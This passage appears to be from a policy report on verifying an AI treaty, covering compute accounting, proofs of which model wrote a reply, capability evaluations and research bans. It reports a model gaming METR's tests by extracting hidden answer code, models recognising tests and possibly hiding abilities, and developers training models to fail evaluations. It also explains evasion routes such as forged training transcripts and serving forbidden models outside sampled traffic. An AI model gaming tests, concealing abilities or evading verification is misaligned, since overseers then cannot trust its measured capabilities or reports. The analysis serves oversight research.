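Using more chips for less time does not reduce the number of fingerprints a violator leaves. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, whether 10,000 H100s work for 28 hours or 32 work for a year. If each chip records a fingerprint about once a month, at random times, the run leaves about 380 either way. A site with 10,000 H100s records about 120,000 fingerprints a year, so inspectors would have to examine about 940 to have a 95% chance of finding one from the forbidden run. If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP, about 94 would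 be enough. Many of the fingerprints will belong to the same few models, which reduces the work.

The re-runs also require little compute. Suppose a developer divides a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP into 1,000 segments, and inspectors repeat 30 of them. The re-runs would use 3% of the original computation, or about eight days on 100 H100s at 40% utilization. If a tenth of the segments are false, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one.

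Re-running the code gives the verifier evidence that the developer used it, which reading the code cannot provide. The MIRI draft's whitelist of training techniques would be hard to enforce without such evidence. Comparing two sets of parameters is arithmetic, but engineers have to read the transcript and decide how close the results must be, so this is a Level 2 check. Re-running also allows attribution, because each fingerprint ties a chip to a particular model.

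### Trust, secrecy and forged transcripts

Shavit's protocol, like operation counters, depends on honest firmware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May, judges that signed statements from chips in a data center controlled by a hostile state are probably insufficient on their own. It mentions an alternative from Mauricio Baker of RAND, in which machines would have to prove what their memory contains or that they have erased it. External network recorders, such as the gateway Cankaya and colleagues designed, could also replace some of the chips' reporting.

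The protocol also requires the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets, because repeating a training segment requires its code, data and parameters. Shavit therefore proposes that inspectors re-run segments in a cluster both sides trust and take away only the result. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip uses it and lets the chip attest to its software, could in principle replace the trusted cluster. But *AViD Workshop 2026* finds that current versions are generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models and offer only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

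Shavit left open the harder problem that a developer might construct a false transcript, with invented data and checkpoints, whose segments still pass when inspectors repeat them. The protocol is secure only if such a forgery takes about as much compute as honest training. Proving that it does would require a new form of proof of learning, researchers' term for evidence that someone carried out a training run. Three years later, the workshop still listed evidence about training as a topic for future research, and Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring engineers to build prototypes of verification systems.

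### Arithmetic that does not repeat exactly

Researchers have made more progress on repeatability. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

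AI chips divide long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, depends on the software and on how many requests the chip handles together. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that in text generation, a single changed token changes everything after it. An inspector who gives the same model the same prompt may therefore get a different reply from the one an honest operator recorded.

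The inspector can avoid this by checking the recorded reply instead of generating a new one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) summarises several such methods from 2025. In one of them, TOPLOC, the operator stores some of the largest values in the model's final layer, which take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token reply. The inspector runs the prompt and reply through the model once and checks that the resulting values are close enough to the stored ones.

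DiFR can make both sides use the same random numbers when choosing tokens, so an honest reply differs from the inspector's predictions only occasionally. In tests, it almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version compressed to 4 bits. Verde removes the differences by fixing the order of operations, but its software slows 32-bit inference on a single chip by 58% to 98%. At the workshop in May, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented another prototype for repeating inference despite these differences.

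These results are useful for a treaty because a verifier who accounts for chip-hours has to confirm the inference an operator declares. They help less with training, where each parameter update carries forward the rounding errors of earlier ones, so differences build up. Re-running short segments from saved checkpoints keeps the differences small, but the verifier still has to accept some discrepancy, and a cheating developer could try to hide undeclared changes within that tolerance.

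All of these methods also require the verifier to have the model. The United States and China will not give each other the parameters of their best models, so even checking a single chatbot reply would require re-running it on a trusted cluster.

### Proving that a model wrote a reply

A verifier can use cryptography to check a model's reply without having the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In November 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released FlashProve, which produces such proofs for language models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

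The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the provider to one set of model parameters without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the provider computes a proof that connects the prompt, the reply and the commitment. Anyone who has the proof and those three items can run the check on an ordinary processor. The check fails if a different model produced the reply.

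Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, with 1,000 rows and columns each, takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product *C*, the verifier can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes only three million multiplications, and a false *C* is extremely unlikely to pass if the random numbers come from a large range. FlashProve has to cover a whole model and keep its parameters secret, so it uses more elaborate methods. The prover encodes the intermediate values of the computation so that one false value would change a large part of the record. The prover then fixes the record with hashes and reveals randomly chosen parts of it, masked so that they don't disclose the parameters.

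Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on a processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one thread. The commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens would take it about nine seconds.

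Producing the proofs still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same prompts with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The ratio to a chatbot's total GPU time is probably lower, because chatbots also generate text, which uses chips less efficiently than reading prompts.

A larger obstacle for a treaty is that FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, which companies don't normally serve. Solberg reports that this version's preferred next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, only about one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Consistent with this estimate, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary serving software matched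 the whole-number model's top choice at every position.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one generated token per request. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts tokens that are not the model's top choice. That makes ordinary replies more likely to pass, but replies from a similar model may pass too. FlashProve also can't check random sampling or detect that the provider cut a reply short.

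Two other systems from November address some of these gaps. Sable, which Solberg developed at MoonMath.ai, proves a whole reply, including random sampling and where the model stopped. FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Liang Song, works with ordinary serving software and proves randomly chosen parts of the computation. The table uses the developers' own measurements.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
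|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| What it proves | whole-number version | whole-number version | samples of ordinary serving |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Prover's time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times | about 103 times |
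| Hides the parameters | yes | no | by design, but the security proof is incomplete |

The ratios have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems by speed. About 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters, so Sable suits openly released models. FlashProve-Next avoids the mismatch with ordinary serving, but at its default settings a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a company that saves money by serving a cheaper model. A state hiding a forbidden model might be content to use it for half of the tokens, so a treaty would need stricter settings, which require more computation.

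None of the three is ready for a treaty. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and does not promise to maintain it. Its researchers proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but they do not guarantee that the fast program matches the protocol exactly. FlashProve also handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while real conversations are often much longer.

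It also covers only inference. If proving training took 70 times as much compute as the training itself, a proof for a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would take more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Re-running 3% of the segments takes less than 3 × 10²² FLOP. Unless proofs come to need far less compute, training should be checked by re-runs, although groups at the workshop discussed proofs of how much computation a training run had used.

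### Serving only approved models

A treaty could require that data centers serve only models from an approved list. Even experts can find it hard to tell two versions of a chatbot apart, but with proofs of which model ran, the verifier needs only a list of approved fingerprints and a program that checks whether a proof matches one of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as suggesting that its method "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", which are limits on how fast companies advance AI.

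The verifier can wait until the replies have gone out, then pick some at random and ask for proofs of only those. As with missing chips, a random sample of 300 would probably expose an unapproved model that wrote 1% of the replies. At FlashProve's measured speed, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, and an ordinary processor could check the proofs in about an hour and a half. The overhead is 70 to 95 times normal inference, and most of it falls on the prover. That is prohibitive for a company that wants to prove every reply, but trivial when a treaty verifier samples a few hundred.

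A proof connects only one reply to one model, so an operator could run an approved model for the inspectors and a forbidden one for everyone else. The verifier therefore needs to draw its sample from a complete record of the messages that enter and leave the data center. The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues would provide that record if it worked as designed. For each message the verifier picked, the operator would hand over the prompt, the reply and a proof.

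The verifier would need to check incoming messages as well as replies. Otherwise an operator could have a forbidden model write the text, paste it into a prompt and ask the approved model to repeat it. The proof would still be valid, because the approved model did produce the reply. Comparing the prompt with the message that entered the building would reveal this, but only if the operator had to disclose any instructions it added. The verifier would also see some customers' private conversations, so the check would have to take place in a secure facility.

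A model used only inside the data center, for instance for AI research, sends no replies to customers, so this check does not cover it. The verifier still has to account for the chips' time, and proofs are weak evidence of how the chips were used, because they show that a computation was performed but not on which chips. Song also cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills a nominally huge model with zeros or simple patterns so that it takes very little work to run. A state could produce valid proofs for such a model, claim that running it had kept thousands of chips busy, and use those chips for training. Inspectors can guard against this by examining a model's parameters before accepting its fingerprint, but the state then has to reveal those parameters in a trusted cluster.

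"Only approved models may be served" becomes a Level 1 obligation if there is a complete record of messages and a proof system that fits the way companies serve models. Both conditions are still some way from being met. If the treaty had to accept replies that only roughly match the model's output, engineers would also have to decide how large a difference to allow, which is Level 2 work.

The arrangement's level depends on how models get onto the list. A treaty could admit every model that existed on the day it took effect, which would take only records and arithmetic. It could instead admit every model whose training stayed below a ceiling, which would need the same checks as any other training limit. If the treaty admits only models that evaluators have found safe, each one needs a Level 3 judgment. Proofs would still let evaluators confirm that customers receive the model that was tested.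 Even slight further training changes the fingerprint, so the developer would have to reapply after every update.

A valid proof shows which model ran, but not whether that model is safe. A user with the right prompt may get an approved model to help write malware, and the proof for that reply will still be valid.

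## Obligations about model capabilities and research

A proof can show that an approved model wrote a reply, but someone must first decide which models to approve. Some obligations depend entirely on that decision, such as a ban on models that could give serious help with biological weapons or could automate AI research. These obligations target the danger directly, but they are the hardest to check from outside the model.

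### Why a total of operations is not enough

The argument that hardware evidence cannot settle such rules has four steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on its algorithms, its training data, its post-training and the computation it gets while in use, as well as on its training compute.
2. Meters, registers and counters measure only computation.
3. The same number of operations can therefore produce models with very different abilities.
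4. To find out whether a particular model has a forbidden ability, somebody has to test it.

GPT-5 illustrates the first step. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, new ways of training models to reason let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now achieve what used to take $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

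The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a verifier who counted compute across the company would have seen an increase. A limit on the whole company might therefore have caught the improvement that a limit on each run would have missed.

Similar gains appear over longer periods. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Better training data may explain much of the progress in such cases. Data also determines which subjects a model knows. If two models were trained with the same number of operations, but only one was trained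 on virology papers, only that one might be useful to someone building a biological weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even after training ends, a model becomes more capable when it gets more computation to work on a problem. A model that passes a safety test with little computation might therefore fail it with more.

### What a test has to show

To verify a rule that bans models with a certain ability, the verifier must prove that a model lacks it. One successful test shows that the model has the ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers wrote poor instructions or gave the model too few tools. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it on similar tasks. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers it currently infeasible to establish an upper limit on what a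 model can do.

When the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had difficulty finding even a best estimate of the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

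GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
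| counted as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

A treaty that prohibited models with a time horizon above 50 hours would allow GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, but ban it under either of the other two scoring methods. The treaty could specify a scoring method in advance, but people would still have to decide which attempts were cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

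METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Two rival states would need to prevent the inspected side from supplying the decisive evidence or vetoing the conclusion.

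Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The AI evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models can recognise tests, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model that recognises a test could also hide an ability, and a state could train it to do so. METR had access to the model's raw written reasoning, which helps evaluators notice such behaviour as long as the developer hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. According to Scher, no evaluation method yet works reliably on models that recognise tests.

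Drafters would also have to define the forbidden ability. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research, and that each leading developer publishes different statistics. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. A treaty could prohibit models above a certain share, but both sides would have to agree on a list of tasks and keep it up to date. Biological weapons raise a different problem, because evaluators can't test a model by letting it help someone build one. They have to use harmless substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and then judge whether good answers amount to "serious help", which is a Level 3 check.

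### Tests with a mechanical result

Some capability tests, however, have results that can be checked without judgment. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models could complete a simulated attack on a computer network. A log can show whether a model reached the last machine. A treaty could forbid any model that completes a specified simulation, and an inspector could check the log without knowing how the model works.

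The verifier can also calculate how many attempts are necessary. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, but about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in sixty attempts. The calculation applies only to one set of instructions, tools and computing limits. Scoring the attempts takes no skill, but choosing the set does, and a better set might raise the success rate from 5% to 50%.

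A mechanical test can therefore prove a violation much more easily than compliance. If the model completes the attack, both states can replay the log and agree on what happened, but if it fails, they have to trust that the evaluators tried hard enough. Such a test would be useful in a treaty for detecting violations, provided that nobody treats a failed attack as proof that the model is safe.

METR's tasks also had automatic scoring, and cheating by models undermined it. Cheating is less of a problem in tests of network attacks, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has arguably demonstrated the forbidden ability. But a model that finds the hidden answer to a research problem has not shown that it can do research.

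If the test is public, a developer can also train its model to fail it. Scher considers removing data on a subject, making a model "unlearn" it, and training the model to refuse, and finds none of these methods robust yet. Testers should therefore be allowed to fine-tune the model, because a little extra training might restore an ability the developer only suppressed. This requires access to the model's parameters, or a trusted site where the developer fine-tunes the model under supervision.

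Scher also suggests combining limits on training data with limits on model abilities. A treaty might allow at most 5% computer code in the training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. Engineers could check the share of code with a small classifier if they could establish which data the developer had used, which makes the data limit a Level 2 obligation. The test score would depend on how well the evaluators drew out the model's abilities.

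### A compute limit in place of a capability limit

The most practical objection to the four-step argument is that the amount of training compute may limit a model's abilities even if it doesn't determine them. If no known method can produce a dangerous model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a verifier who has confirmed that no run exceeded that amount doesn't need to test the models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that this is plausible because more compute has reliably made models more capable, which is why developers spend so much on it.

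The EU's AI Act already uses compute in this way. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high impact capabilities", and their developers must assess and reduce the risks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises the fixed threshold because the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. It cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. If the European rule wrongly includes a model, the developer has some extra work to do, but a prohibition at the same threshold would stop the model from being built.

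The main drawback of using compute as a substitute for capability is that a low ceiling blocks large models for translation or medicine along with dangerous ones. The ceiling also has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model whose training took 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a state could easily keep a copy, and its rival could not verify that it had deleted them all. Once a dangerous model exists, the verifier has to monitor the use of small clusters as well as training.

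A ceiling also becomes less protective as software improves, and researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens. The MIRI draft's factor of three a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one capability score and relates it to training compute and release date. With constant compute, the score rises by 0.297 a year. It rises by 0.168 whenever compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. One year of better software is therefore worth an increase in compute by a factor of

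exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measures how quickly the compute needed fell. A weighted average of the results gives a factor of 60 a year, while the median gives 16. The paper's overall estimate is 20. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of 10, but adds that this might change from day to day.

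The table uses these estimates to show how long it would be before a run at a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If software improves by a factor of *g* each year, this time is ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years. The ranges come from each source's range for *g*.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time to a hundredfold gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 years | 1.1 to 11 years |
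| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.6 years | 1.2 years to never |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 years | 1.2 to 6.6 years |
| MIRI | 20 | 1.5 years | 10 months to 6.6 years |

The estimates vary so much because developers publish little about their training compute and because tests become too easy within a few years. The higher figures may overstate how quickly a treaty ceiling would become ineffective, for two reasons. First, MIRI measured how little compute developers need to match an ability that already exists. Second, some developers catch up by training on the outputs of a stronger model, and they would eventually be unable to do this if the treaty stopped anyone from building stronger models.

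Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains are like this, progress would slow considerably once compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which progress would stop.

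This is encouraging for supporters of a ceiling, but the evidence is limited. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about modern models are extrapolations over five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found improvements that work at large scale because they were building ever larger models. Under a treaty, they would look for improvements that work below the ceiling.

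AI systems could speed up this search. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and found that it did in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. His model doesn't include how a shortage of compute for training or experiments could slow progress, so it may overstate the risk under a strict ceiling.

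A treaty could regularly lower its compute limit to keep up with these gains, but inspectors would then have to find even smaller hidden clusters. A compute limit can therefore replace a capability limit for a few years, but it would last longer only if software progress slowed.

### Bans on research

The MIRI draft would ban some research to slow software progress. The ban covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, partly because a breakthrough can arrive with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent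 to about two years of normal progress.

A chip inspector would have had little chance of noticing its invention. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the published experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on a single machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft allows to go unmonitored, could perform that many operations in about 42 minutes at the speed the draft assumes.

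Barnett examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, roughly 10²¹ FLOP. The draft's oversight of training begins at ten times that amount. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they only made the same calculations run faster.

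These figures probably understate the compute that research takes, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Compute requirements are also growing. If Barnett's trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and, unless its operations were negligible, about 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban would therefore be easier to check at a large laboratory than in a small secret group. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, so past use is a poor guide to what a secret group would need.

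Since chips reveal so little, the verifier has to rely mainly on people. Scher lists 28 possible measures and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct. It also provides for tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors in organisations whose lawful work resembles forbidden research.

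This is feasible only if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Interviewing 5,000 people a year is realistic, but the interviews would miss an unknown student with a new idea.

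Governments have given people reasons to cooperate before. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their knowledge. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, which could matter more than money to someone exposing a government project.

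A tip is only useful if inspectors can follow it up. The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. But each inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, though no state has ever requested one.

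Even an imperfect ban could slow progress, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose software had been improving tenfold a year and effort fell to 10%. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain would take 20 years instead of two. But researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so a tenth of them may produce more than a tenth of the progress. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on research output raised to a power of at most one. If output fell as much as effort and that power were one half, progress would fall to about 32% of its earlier rate, and the same gain would take about six years.

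Research bans do not fit any of the three levels well. Checking where someone works takes only records, but judging whether a witness is lying is neither arithmetic nor machine learning, and polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable for screening. Deciding whether a project is forbidden takes expertise in AI, and two experts may disagree about where an idea will lead. The review of training code at monitored sites fits best, as a Level 2 check. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but inspectors would see an unfamiliar method if the group used it at a large declared site.

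The checks on people also assume that people do the research, but Scher expects that AI systems may do much of it by the time a treaty takes effect. Offering asylum and tracking job changes would not work for AI systems, which are also easy to copy. Inspectors would instead have to search prompts and replies for forbidden research, which users could disguise, or allow only models that cannot do such research. Enforcing that limit on models would require the same capability tests that evaluators cannot yet perform reliably.
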